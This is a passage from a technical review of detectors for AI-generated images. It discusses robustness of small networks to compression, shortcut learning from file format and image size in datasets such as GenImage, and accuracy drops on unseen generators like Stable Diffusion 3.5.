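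All of these scores come from tests in which the same eight generators supplied the training and test images. LAID therefore shows that a very small network can learn the traces of eight generators at once, but it provides no evidence on whether a small network can detect images from a ninth generator as well as a large one can.

### After cropping, blur, noise and JPEG

Chivaran and Ni then altered the test images. They cut away 5–20% of the picture and resized the rest, blurred it, added noise, or saved it as a JPEG at a quality between 25 and 90. In a mixed test, each alteration had a 50% chance of being applied. These are the results for the pixel versions, in the same order as before:

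| Network | Crop | Blur | Noise | JPEG | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet | 69.25% | 51.66% | 76.16% | 74.75% | 61.41% |
| ShuffleNet | 80.50% | 52.66% | 79.38% | 82.31% | 68.16% |
| SqueezeNet | 79.84% | 54.22% | 81.91% | 81.94% | 68.94% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 82.84% | 55.62% | 83.41% | 84.09% | 73.44% |
| EdgeNeXt | 80.41% | 53.09% | 77.47% | 78.69% | 67.72% |
| MobileViTV2 | 82.81% | 52.44% | 80.09% | 62.47% | 64.97% |
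| MobileViT | 81.50% | 52.12% | 78.75% | 65.06% | 63.53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.03% | 52.72% | 77.44% | 58.44% | 63.56% |
| RegNet | 83.41% | 52.94% | 87.09% | 63.44% | 65.66% |
| SpottingDiffusion | 86.12% | 52.78% | 79.16% | 58.81% | 62.59% |
| FastViT | 88.75% | 55.47% | 82.44% | 60.94% | 65.09% |
| Lađević and colleagues | 80.78% | 51.03% | 82.54% | 54.59% | 59.59% |

Blur left every network's accuracy close to chance. JPEG compression reversed much of the earlier ranking, and the network that had been most accurate on unaltered images became the least accurate. MobileNetV3-Small kept an accuracy of 84.09%, while MobileNetV2 kept only 58.44%.

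In Chivaran and Ni's results, a small network's accuracy on unaltered images is a better guide to how well it tolerates JPEG compression than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. Apart from MnasNet, the four networks that scored below 96% on unaltered images scored 79–84% after compression, and the seven that scored above 97% fell to 55–65%. The more accurate networks probably gained their last few points from very fine differences that JPEG removes. MobileNetV3-Small discards so much detail early that it may have had to rely on coarser differences. Chivaran and Ni suggest that small convolutional networks tolerate compression better than small transformers, but this doesn't fit their results well. MobileNetV2 and RegNet are convolutional and lost more than 30 points each, while EdgeNeXt, which they class as a transformer, still scored 78.69%.

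Chivaran and Ni describe no blurring or compression in their training procedure, so small networks could do better than these results. The ResNet-50 that Dell'Anna and colleagues trained on compressed images held up much better on images shared on social media. It is an open question whether a MobileNet would gain as much from the same training.

The spectrum versions did far worse. Those that had scored over 99% on unaltered images fell to about 50% under every kind of alteration, even cropping. On noisy images, nine of the twelve scored exactly 50.00%, the score a detector gets by giving every image the same label. Chivaran and Ni point out that small changes to the pixels can greatly change the spectrum. The high scores on unaltered images may also be partly due to GenImage's real and generated images having different file formats, although this is an inference that LAID doesn't test.

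### A fusion score that no system could reach

LAID also reports much higher scores from combining the pixel and spectrum versions of each network, counting an image as correct if either version labels it correctly. Under JPEG compression, MobileNetV3-Small rose from 84.09% to 93.88%, and MobileViT from 65.06% to 99.50%. This rule can't be applied to a new image, because when the two versions disagree, a system would need to know the correct label to choose between them.

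The rule can make useless detectors look perfect. If one detector labels every image real and another labels every image AI-generated, one of them is always right, so the pair scores 100%. Something similar may have happened with MobileViT, whose spectrum and pixel versions could both be weak detectors biased in opposite directions. If the spectrum version gave every compressed image the same label, it got all of one class right. The combined score of 99.50% would then mean that the pixel version got 99% of the other class right, and its 65% average would mean that it got only 31% of the first class right.

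A working system has to turn the two scores into one verdict, for instance by averaging them, but the combination can perform worse than one detector alone. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of three detectors and found that one of them did better alone, once its scores had been rescaled with two fitted numbers. The combination was also slow because one detector, AIDE, took 4.2 seconds per image, largely because three copies of a network had to run on an ordinary processor. The other two detectors together took 0.05 seconds.

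### One MobileNetV2 detector, three scores

SpottingDiffusion, one of the two baselines in LAID, is a MobileNetV2 with a larger head. It scored 98.74% in LAID, but its developers had reported 77.79% on images collected from the web. On a second set of 120 popular pictures from online forums, it scored 62.5%.

The training explains part of the difference. The developers froze the backbone and trained only the head, on about 8,500 images, with Stable Diffusion as the only generator. Chivaran and Ni fine-tuned the network on 100,000 images from eight generators and used a learning rate ten times as high. The test images differed too. The 77.79% score comes from test images in the same collection as the training images, so unfamiliar generators can't account for it. In the forum set, two-thirds of the generated images came from Midjourney and DALL·E 2, neither of which was in the training data.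 That set has only 120 images, so its score is a rough estimate.

SpottingDiffusion also shows that parameter count can be a poor guide to accuracy. Most of its 23 million parameters are probably in the head. For a 256 × 256 image, MobileNetV2 ends with an 8 × 8 grid of 1,280 channels, or 81,920 numbers, and connecting them all to a layer of 256 units takes 21 million weights. The plain MobileNetV2 in LAID has about a tenth as many parameters as SpottingDiffusion. It scored 0.9 points lower on unaltered images and did equally badly after compression.

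### Running times on phones and elsewhere

The designers of MobileNetV3 timed their networks on three generations of Google's Pixel phones, using one processor core and one image at a time:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 64 ms | 76 ms | 56 ms |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 75.2% | 51 ms | 61 ms | 44 ms |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.4% | 15.8 ms | 19.4 ms | 14.4 ms |

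These are ImageNet classifiers, but a detector with the same backbone should take about as long, because the 1,000-class output layer accounts for less than 2% of MobileNetV3-Small's operations. Even on phones from the 2010s, MobileNetV3-Small could process more than 50 images a second.

Operation counts predict such times only roughly. MobileNetV3-Small needs 5.4 times fewer operations than MobileNetV2 but ran about four times as fast. Software also affects speed. Without an optimised version of h-swish, MobileNetV3-Large took 57.5 milliseconds on the Pixel 1 instead of 51.4. *MobileOne* (2022) notes that only some hardware has this optimisation, and it replaced h-swish with a simpler function before timing MobileNetV3 for comparison.

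Reported speed also depends on which steps are timed. *MobileAgeNet* (2026) describes a small network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. On a Motorola Edge 40, the network took 14.4 milliseconds when the test included preparing the image and moving data through memory, but less than one millisecond when it covered only the core computation.

Another way to fit a detector on a phone is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited number of levels. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and with 4 bits only 16. Quantisation lowered MobileNetV3-Small's ImageNet accuracy from 67.4% to 64.9%, but detectors can lose much more. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeFakeQ*, tested several methods on detectors of manipulated faces. One detector, UCF, scored 77.9% at its full size of 91.6 megabytes. Three general-purpose methods reduced its score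 to between 45% and 52%. With DeFakeQ, which gives more bits to the layers that matter most and keeps some channels at full precision, it scored 70.7% at 9.1 megabytes. Rounding the weights evidently damages a network's response to faint traces more than its ability to recognise objects.

A detector can also run in a web browser, where download size matters. *DejAIvu* (2025), which describes a browser tool for spotting AI art, compares a 9.2-megabyte MobileNetV2 with a 90.6-megabyte ResNet-50. The tool uses the ResNet-50, which was 97.1% accurate, because the smaller network had lower recall and a larger share of the images it flagged were human-made.

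Some other detectors need far more computation than any of these. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) timed two methods that must regenerate each image before classifying it. On a powerful graphics card, one took 0.04 seconds per image and the other 1.5 seconds. A recent challenge entry had about 14 billion parameters, several thousand times as many as a MobileNet.

A platform could run a small detector on every image and a large one only on suspicious images. With MobileNetV3-Small on every upload and ConvNeXt-Base on the highest-scoring 5%, the average computation would be 0.06 + 0.05 × 15.4 = 0.83 GFLOPs per image, about a twentieth of running ConvNeXt-Base on everything. But the large detector would never run on the fakes that the small one misses. *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026) proposes a reduced video detector for this kind of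 first check. It cuts memory use from 1.6 gigabytes to 164 megabytes and the time per frame from 7.6 to 2.0 milliseconds, but its AUC is only 0.756, so it would let many fakes through.

### Decision trees instead of a neural network

*Detecting Diffusion-generated Images via Dynamic Assembly Forests* (Fu and Li, 2026) describes a detector called DAF that uses decision trees instead of a neural network. A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain measurement exceeds 0.3, and a forest combines the predictions of many trees. DAF stacks its forests in three layers. The first receives the image's measurements, and each later layer receives those measurements and the predictions of the layer before it.

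Fu and Li chose the measurements by hand. They divide a 256 × 256 image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and record the directions in which brightness changes and the strength of different frequencies in each patch. They then average these measurements over larger and larger groups of patches to give the trees both fine and coarse information.

Training a forest normally requires holding all the training data in memory at once. DAF avoids this by building several forests, each on a random 10% of the images, and keeping the parts that do best on other images. Images that a forest misclassifies are more likely to appear in the next sample. Both training and testing ran on an ordinary desktop processor, without a graphics card.

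DAF averaged about 99% accuracy across eleven diffusion generators and two kinds of subject matter after training on 40,000 real images and 40,000 generated by ADM. Fu and Li also tried adding features from a trained ResNet-18, which helped on images similar to the training data but lowered accuracy on others. When the detector was trained on bedroom images, adding these features cut its accuracy on ADM images of other subjects from 96.5% to 54.7%. DAF's hand-chosen measurements evidently depended less on what the pictures showed than the ResNet-18 features did.

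DAF did much less well on Chameleon, the separately collected test set, scoring 61.14% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best of the ten neural detectors in that comparison scored only 1.46 points higher, at 62.60%, and neither result is good enough to rely on. DAF also became less accurate under blur and JPEG compression, and strong alterations reduced its accuracy more than DIRE's. Fu and Li describe DAF as much smaller and less computationally demanding than neural detectors, but they give no parameter count or running time, and they acknowledge that computing the measurements on an ordinary processor may be slow. It is unclear whether DAF runs faster than MobileNetV3-Small, because the two have not been timed on the same device.

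## When the detector learns the file format instead of the image

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) borrow a general definition from machine learning, in which a shortcut is a rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. A shortcut usually comes from how people assembled the training images, including where they found the photographs, how large the files were and which format they used, whereas a generator's trace is in the pixels before anyone saves the picture.

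### A perfect score without any knowledge of generators

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs saved as JPEGs and 1,000 generated images saved as PNGs, a format that keeps every pixel value exactly. A simple program can detect the jumps in brightness between JPEG blocks. It measures the average difference between neighbouring pixels across block borders and subtracts the average difference inside the blocks. For one of the photographs, this might be 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3, and for a generated image 5.0 − 5.0 = 0. The program calls an image AI-generated if the result is below 0.1. If this rule works for every file in the collection, these are its scores:

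| Human-made images | Generated images | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | PNG | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| JPEG | JPEG | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| PNG, never compressed | PNG | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| PNG, never compressed | JPEG | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Testing on held-out images from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because their formats differ in the same way. Converting the JPEGs to PNG wouldn't fix it either, since the new files would preserve the block borders exactly.

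*RIGID* (2024) cites a finding that the reconstruction-based detector DIRE got its excellent original results because the real images were saved as JPEGs and the generated ones as PNGs. The paper therefore converts both classes to JPEG before testing DIRE.

### GenImage

The best-studied case is *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which combines the 1,331,167 photographs in ImageNet with 1,350,000 generated images, in nearly equal numbers from eight generators. Most of the prompts were "photo of" followed by the name of an ImageNet category, so the real and generated images show roughly the same subjects.

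Each generator's images form a subset with their own real photographs. Researchers usually train on one subset and test on all eight. These are Zhu and colleagues' results for two ResNet-50 detectors:

| Test generator | Image width and height | Trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Trained on ADM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 512 | 99.9% | 53.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 99.7% | 53.2% |
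| Wukong | 512 | 98.2% | 53.0% |
| Midjourney | 1,024 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| ADM | 256 | 53.5% | 99.0% |
| GLIDE | 256 | 61.9% | 97.1% |
| VQDM | 256 | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| BigGAN | 128 | 52.0% | 88.3% |

The detectors often did well on generators whose images were the same size as those in training. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the ADM detector did badly on VQDM, whose images were the same size as ADM's, and well on BigGAN, whose images were not. Similar generators may also leave similar traces in their images. Still, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found the pattern suspicious enough to investigate in *Fake or JPEG?*.

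### How Grommelt and colleagues found the shortcuts

GenImage's real photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, and its generated images are PNGs. The photographs vary in size, with many around 450 × 450 pixels, while each generator produces images of a single size. Grommelt and colleagues found similar differences between real and generated images in five other collections, including the ProGAN collection that established the usual way to train detectors. Most of the real images in the ProGAN collection had been JPEGs before its makers saved them as PNGs.

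They first applied JPEG compression to GenImage's generated test images. Even at quality 95, where people can barely see a difference from the original, accuracy averaged only 53.9% over all pairs of training and test generators, and the detectors now classified most generated images as real. This didn't prove that the detectors had learned to detect JPEG compression, because compression can also destroy the traces a generator leaves.

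To separate the two explanations, the team compressed real photographs that had never been JPEGs. These were faces from a collection called FFHQ, and the detector had trained on GenImage's Midjourney subset:

| Version of the real photographs | Correctly called real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

A real photograph contains no generator traces for compression to remove, so the compression itself must have made the detector more likely to call it real. The detector evidently used other evidence too, since it called four-fifths of the uncompressed photographs real.

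The original detectors recognised almost all of GenImage's real photographs by their compression, so the team had to retrain them to test the effect of image size. The new training set contained real photographs of compression quality 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. The team then sorted real photographs by size and found that the detectors made more mistakes on those close in size to the generated images from training. The BigGAN detector, for instance, did worst on photographs with a side of 100–150 pixels.

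A detector can pick up an image's original size even if it resizes every image to 224 × 224, because different amounts of shrinking smooth the pixels differently. Shrinking a 450-pixel photograph to that size roughly halves its width, while shrinking a 256-pixel GLIDE image reduces its width by only an eighth.

### What changed after they removed them

Matching the compression made the detectors much less sensitive to it. Average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images at quality 95, and from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60.

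Grommelt and colleagues then matched image size as well. They used only the three generators that make 512 × 512 images, paired these images with photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, and kept equal numbers of real and generated images in every ImageNet category. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy over all eight test generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a small version of the Swin transformer.

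These averages include the generator used in training and others that produce images of the same size, on which accuracy fell slightly. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, so some of their earlier success there apparently came from the shared image size. Accuracy rose on generators with other image sizes. In Zhu and colleagues' table, the detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 56% on the five generators in that group. Its new average over all eight generators was 83.4%, so it must have averaged at least 73% on those five, even if it scored 100% on the other three.

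Part of the improvement may come from the test itself, since the team also compressed the PNG test images for the new detectors. But removing a size shortcut would plausibly help, because a detector that has learned to associate one amount of shrinking with generated images will tend to classify generated images of any other size as real.

Matching compression alone slightly improved transfer between the eight subsets, which is harder to explain. All eight have the same difference in format, so a detector of JPEG compression should already transfer well between them. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEGs imitate compression marks. The original detectors may have learned to tell real marks from one generator's imitations, which would be less useful on another generator.

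GenImage is still a standard test. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) follows the usual setup, treating Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the familiar generator and the other seven as unfamiliar. Scores on GenImage's original files may partly reflect these shortcuts. The MobileNets in LAID were apparently tested on those files.

### Subject matter as a shortcut

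If the human-made images are old paintings and the generated ones are new, a network can learn to tell them apart by cracked varnish, signs of scanning or period clothing. AI-ArtBench has a mild form of this problem, because most of its human works are scans. GenImage avoids the most obvious form by using the same subject categories for real and generated images, but Grommelt and colleagues note that a difference in style could remain. GenImage's real photographs come from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a much larger collection of web images.

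Pretrained backbones can make this shortcut easy to learn. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, plotted CLIP's outputs for real and generated images and found that the outputs grouped by the images' subject rather than by whether the images were real. If the real and generated training images differ in subject, a head trained on those outputs can learn to classify by subject.

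The bias can appear even without training on labelled fakes. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* scores each image by comparing it with two sentences that are identical except that one calls the image real and the other calls it AI-generated. Real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations more "generated" than real photographs. One likely reason is that the AI-generated images in the backbone's pretraining data included more paintings and illustrations.

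The search terms used to collect images matter too. One benchmark described in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning* used the same terms for real and generated images, while another used photography hashtags to find real images and AI-art hashtags to find generated ones. Images found with these different hashtags probably differ in subject and style as well as origin.

### Resolution in newer test sets

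Image size separates real from generated images even better in Chameleon, whose images come from the web, than in GenImage. Pandey found that all 14,863 of Chameleon's real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector using only width could label every image that isn't 500 pixels wide as AI-generated and catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false positives. The real files may be fixed-width previews of larger originals.

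A test set can contain a shortcut that some detectors don't use. DAF and the ten neural detectors compared with it did so badly on Chameleon that they can't have relied much on image width. A detector trained or tuned on Chameleon itself is at greater risk of relying on it.

Real and generated images can differ in compression even when all of them are JPEGs rather than a mix of JPEGs and PNGs. *Fusion Under Component Failure* tested detectors on 1,000 real faces and 1,000 StyleGAN faces, all 1,024 × 1,024 JPEGs. The two classes were compressed so differently that the file headers alone were enough to tell them apart. One detector had an AUC of 0.9961 on these images, and it's unclear how much of that came from the faces and how much from the compression.

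### Tests that expose a shortcut

The simplest test for a format shortcut is to recompress both classes in the same way. If the detector's score doesn't drop, it doesn't depend on one class being JPEG and the other PNG. But an image saved at quality 75 and again at quality 99 still carries most of the marks of the first save, so the detector could be using the earlier compression. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) warns that recompression can also create a new shortcut, because images that were already JPEGs then show recognisable signs of double compression. A drop in the score is ambiguous too, since recompression may have removed traces of AI generation.

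Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, ran this test on 1,500 GenImage images with detectors that need no training. Saving every image as a JPEG at quality 95 changed the overall AUCs by no more than about 0.01, but it mattered more for claims about robustness. On the original files, heavy compression raised one detector's AUC from 0.740 to 0.762, which made compression appear to help. When all the images started as JPEGs, the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from BigGAN.

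Swapping the formats is a stricter test, because a detector that relies on format will get the classes backwards. Ricker and colleagues trained three small CLIP detectors on 800 real photographs and 800 images from the generator FLUX, with different compression for each detector. They then compressed test images and measured the change in score:

shift = score after compression − score before

| Training images | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images |
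|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real JPEG, generated uncompressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Real uncompressed, generated JPEG | +0.62 | +0.25 |

If compression only hides the evidence, scores should rise for real images and fall for generated ones by similar amounts. If scores for both classes shift strongly in the same direction, the detector is treating compression as a sign of one class. Ordinary robustness tests, which compress both classes and report accuracy, gave similar results for the two detectors biased in opposite directions.

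Accuracy was also misleading in Ricker and colleagues' audit of six published detectors. Compression lowered AIDE's scores by 0.55 on real images and 0.53 on generated ones, yet its average accuracy and AUC went up. AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, so the format difference in GenImage could explain the shift, though Ricker and colleagues point to AIDE's use of fine frequency detail. Each of the six detectors was biased by at least one of the changes tested, which were JPEG compression, WebP (another compressed format), enlarging, shrinking, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and passing a swap test for one property doesn't rule out bias from another.

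Matching sizes removes width and height as clues, but the method of matching can introduce another difference. Pandey tested this on Synthbuster, which contains 1,000 camera photographs and, for each one, nine images made by different generators from a description of it. The photographs are much larger than most of the generated images. When Pandey shrank them to match, a detector trained only on real photographs and their autoencoder copies caught 84.5% of the fakes at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, about 4 points more than a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. When Pandey cropped the photographs instead, the first detector caught 68.2%, almost 10 points less than the second. Shrinking changes a photograph's fine texture, and cropping shows only a small part of the scene, so a result is more convincing if it holds under both.

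Finally, a tester can pair each human-made image with a generated one of the same subject, as Synthbuster does. A good score then can't come from one class having more dogs or beaches. It could still come from differences in lighting, composition or style, which a short description doesn't specify. Pairing also doesn't control for file format. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) chose Synthbuster partly because its files were supposedly uncompressed, but Ricker and colleagues left out the images from Adobe's generator Firefly because those PNGs had previously been JPEGs.

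Passing all four tests makes a shortcut less likely, but *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) points out that detectors can still learn shortcuts that nobody has identified.

### Could a shortcut be useful anyway?

If generated images are PNGs more often than photographs are, a detector that ignores the format discards real evidence. Suppose 80% of the generated images that people upload to a website are PNGs, compared with 10% of the human-made ones. PNGs are then eight times as common among the generated images.

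File format stops being evidence if the website converts every upload to JPEG before the detector runs. A network that has learned to associate JPEG with human-made images would then do worse than one that ignores format, because it would tend to label fakes as human-made. Anyone who wants to deceive it can also re-save a fake as a JPEG in seconds. People who upload screenshots and digital drawings, which are often PNGs, would be most at risk of false accusations. A developer who wants to use the format can read it from the file with a separate program, and switch that program off when the format stops being informative.

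*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that pretrained backbones that are more sensitive to camera settings and image processing are also noticeably better at detecting generated images. Marks left by a camera are relevant evidence that a camera took the picture, unlike a file format chosen afterwards. But cameras and processing software change, so a detector that has learned the marks of one set of cameras may misjudge photographs from another.

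## Images from generators the detector has never seen

A detector that has learned no shortcuts can still fail on a new generator. Its training images come from generators that existed at the time, while more and more of the images it has to judge come from later ones. Many researchers have hoped for a universal detector, which would learn from a few generators and work on all of them. The argument for one has four premises:

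1. Every generator leaves traces in its images.
2. Different generators share some of these traces.
3. A classifier trained on a few generators learns the shared traces.
4. The shared traces survive in the images that people actually meet.

The argument also holds only if the same trace satisfies all four premises. A detector gains little from a trace that every generator leaves but JPEG compression erases, or from a durable trace that only one generator leaves.

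### Which traces generators have in common

In principle, a generator could leave no trace. If its images followed exactly the same distribution as human-made ones, any detector's recall would equal its false positive rate. Its balanced accuracy, which is ½ + (recall − false positive rate) / 2, would then be 50%. Developers train generators to match the distribution of human-made images as closely as they can.

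Classifiers can still learn to detect images from recent generators. Ding and colleagues trained a small network, with 1.04 million parameters, on images from all 26 of the 2025 and 2026 generators in their collection. Its average precision ranged from 83.5% on ERNIE-Image to 99.9% on GPT-Image-1.5, and was at least 95% on 17 of the 26. They had matched the real and generated images by topic and saved them all as JPEGs, so differences in topic or file format can't explain these results. But the network's accuracy dropped from 88.5% to about 69% on two other datasets, so some of what it learned was specific to the collection.

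The evidence that generators share traces is more mixed. The 2019 detector trained on ProGAN did well on several other GANs, and Corvi and colleagues' detector, trained on Latent Diffusion, did well on Stable Diffusion but not on DALL·E 2. In their study of pattern and content bias, Zhang and colleagues averaged the spectra of images from several generators and found a different pattern for each. They also trained a classifier on CLIP's outputs, and its outputs for generated images formed a separate cluster for each generator, even though the only training labels were real and generated. This shows that the classifier had learned a good deal that was specific to each generator, but the generators could still share a trace, since the clusters could differ in some respects and agree in others.

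### Why training favours the wrong traces

Even if a shared trace exists, ordinary training has no reason to prefer it. Suppose a detector uses two measurements of an image, each of which varies with a standard deviation of 1. A trace common to all generators raises the first measurement by 1 on average. Another trace raises the second by 3, but only in images from the training generators. If the measurements are independent and follow bell curves, the most accurate rule on the training data is

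z = x₁ + 3x₂ − 5

with an image labelled AI-generated when z is above 0. Real images average −5 and generated training images average +5. Images from a new generator, which have only the common trace, average −4. The table compares this rule with one that uses the common trace alone.

| Rule | Recall, training generators | Recall, new generator | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 | 94% | 10% | 6% |
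| z = x₁ − 0.5 | 69% | 69% | 31% |

Training will select the first rule because it makes far fewer mistakes on the available images. The validation score will also be excellent if the validation images come from the same generators. When fakes from the new generator appear, the false positive rate stays at 6% because the real images haven't changed, and nearly all the new errors are missed fakes.

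### Five detectors and one new generator

Thakur and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real detectors. They trained heads on five frozen backbones, using human artworks and images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then tested the detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose denoising network is a transformer instead of a U-Net.

Thakur and colleagues wanted the new images to show much the same subjects as human art. They set aside 10,000 human artworks, 1,000 in each of ten styles, and described each one using CLIP Interrogator, a program that writes a caption and adds terms for artists and styles that match the picture. They prompted the generator with this description, preceded by the style and the painting's title. The test set consisted of the 10,000 new images and the 10,000 artworks used to prompt them, none of which had been in the training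 data. They kept the thresholds they had set using the validation images.

| Backbone | Balanced accuracy, training generators | Balanced accuracy, new generator | Recall, new generator | False positive rate, new test | AUC, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.966 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 0.926 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 47.5% | 4.3% | 0.880 |
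| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% | 3.7% | 0.878 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 41.9% | 8.2% | 0.796 |

Every detector lost more than 20 points of balanced accuracy, almost all of it from missed fakes. ConvNeXt-Base caught 97.3% of the images from the two older generators but only 55.6% of the 10,000 images from the new one. Its false positive rate was 2.7% in both tests. CLIP lost slightly more accuracy than ConvNeXt-Base but remained ahead. ResNet-50 beat EfficientNet-B0 on the older generators but did no better on the new one, so a lead on familiar generators doesn't necessarily carry over to new ones.

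The steady false positive rates are weak evidence of how real images from other sources would fare, because the human artworks in both tests came from the same collection. When Ding and colleagues retrained the 2019 detector on their own collection and tested it on the two other datasets, it caught at least 80% of the generated images but wrongly flagged 44% of the real ones in one dataset and 51% in the other. A detector can miss generated images or wrongly flag real ones, depending on whether the generated images, the real images or both differ from its training images.

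### A good ranking with a poor threshold

ConvNeXt-Base had a recall of only 55.6% despite an AUC of 0.926, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the detector's threshold. Most human artworks scored close to 0, while the scores of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images were spread over a wide range. A generated image that scored 0.3 would rank above most human artworks but still fall below the threshold of 0.53.

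If the logits of human and generated images are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.926 means that the average image from the new generators scores about 2.0 standard deviations above the average human artwork, compared with about 3.8 for the old generators. At a false positive rate of 2.7%, this rough model predicts a recall of 55%, almost exactly what Thakur and colleagues measured.

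On the same assumption, the best possible threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 85%. ConvNeXt-Base lost roughly 12 or 13 of its 21 points because it separated human and AI-generated images less well, which no change of threshold can fix. It lost the other 8 or so because the threshold no longer suited the images. Changing the threshold to recover those 8 points would raise the false positive rate to about 15%, so the detector would wrongly flag around 1,500 of the 10,000 human artworks instead of 270.

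### Styles and heat maps

The results varied widely by style. Averaged over the five detectors, recall on the new images was 34% for Realism, 76% for ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints and paintings), and below 57% for the other eight styles. ConvNeXt-Base's balanced accuracy was 66.6% on Realism and 94.3% on ukiyo-e. It had scored at least 94% in every style on the old generators, so most of the difficulty with Realism appeared only with the new generator.

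Thakur and colleagues suggest that ukiyo-e's flat colours and bold outlines remain distinctive in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. But in their own quality checks, the generated ukiyo-e pictures were at least two and a half times as far from the human originals as those in any other style, by one standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The generator may therefore imitate ukiyo-e badly, and the detectors could be responding to poor imitation as much as to a trace the generator leaves in the pixels.

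The team used Grad-CAM to make heat maps of the regions that raised ConvNeXt-Base's score for a picture. They examined one picture per style in each of three groups. For correctly detected images from the old generators, the maps were strong and concentrated on faces, outlines and heavily textured areas. For missed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the maps were weak and scattered, often near the edges. For human artworks wrongly called AI-generated, the maps were again concentrated, often on faces or the borders of picture frames.

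These maps are consistent with the new images lacking the cues the detector had learned, but they add little independent evidence. The team chose the missed images with the lowest scores, and a map of what raised the score is bound to be faint when hardly anything raised it. The maps are also too coarse to show whether the detector responded to a face or to fine texture within it, because they come from ConvNeXt's final 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels of the resized picture.

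### Other possible causes of the drop

Differences in image size don't explain the failure. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 images are 768 × 768 pixels, the same size as the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images that Rammuni Silva and colleagues made, while the human artworks are much smaller. If the detectors had learned to associate heavy shrinking with AI-generated images, they should have caught the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images easily.

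The difference in prompts is a more serious problem. The AI-generated training images came from one short prompt per style, while the new images came from detailed descriptions of particular paintings. The new images may therefore resemble human art more closely in subject and composition, whatever generator made them. A head on a frozen backbone could have relied partly on subject and composition. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differ, but they didn't run the new prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the prompts rather than the generator.

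They also froze the backbones, used no augmentation and shrank every picture to 224 × 224. Shrinking from 768 pixels removes any pattern that repeats more often than about every 7 pixels. A detector fine-tuned on full-resolution crops might have done better, or it might have learned the old generators' traces even more closely.

The frozen design is probably not the main cause. *SSAFE* describes four detectors with frozen encoders, each trained on a different collection of images. The detector trained on images from only two generation methods scored 68.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger version of the model that Thakur and colleagues used. Those trained on 8, 28 and 35 methods scored 99.0%, 97.2% and 98.7%. The 8-method collection had only 10,000 training images, while the two-method collection had 288,000, so variety seems to have mattered much more than quantity. However, the more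 varied collections may include close relatives of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which would make the task easier.

One new generator can't show how detectors generally age. For that, a test needs many generators in order of release.

### Generators in order of release

Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, arranged 36 generators by release date, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX.1 in August 2024. They divided these into nine groups of four. As in the comparison of resizing with cropping, which Pellegrini and colleagues later ran on this benchmark, a detector trains on every group so far and then faces the next one. These are the average results on the next four generators, using resized images:

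| Backbone | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CLIP pretraining) | 0.818 | 0.777 | 73.4% | 69.9% |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP pretraining) | 0.920 | 0.885 | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (DINOv2 pretraining) | 0.942 | 0.885 | 84.1% | 79.3% |

Fine-tuning helped all three backbones, which suggests that Thakur and colleagues' detectors might have gained something from it too.

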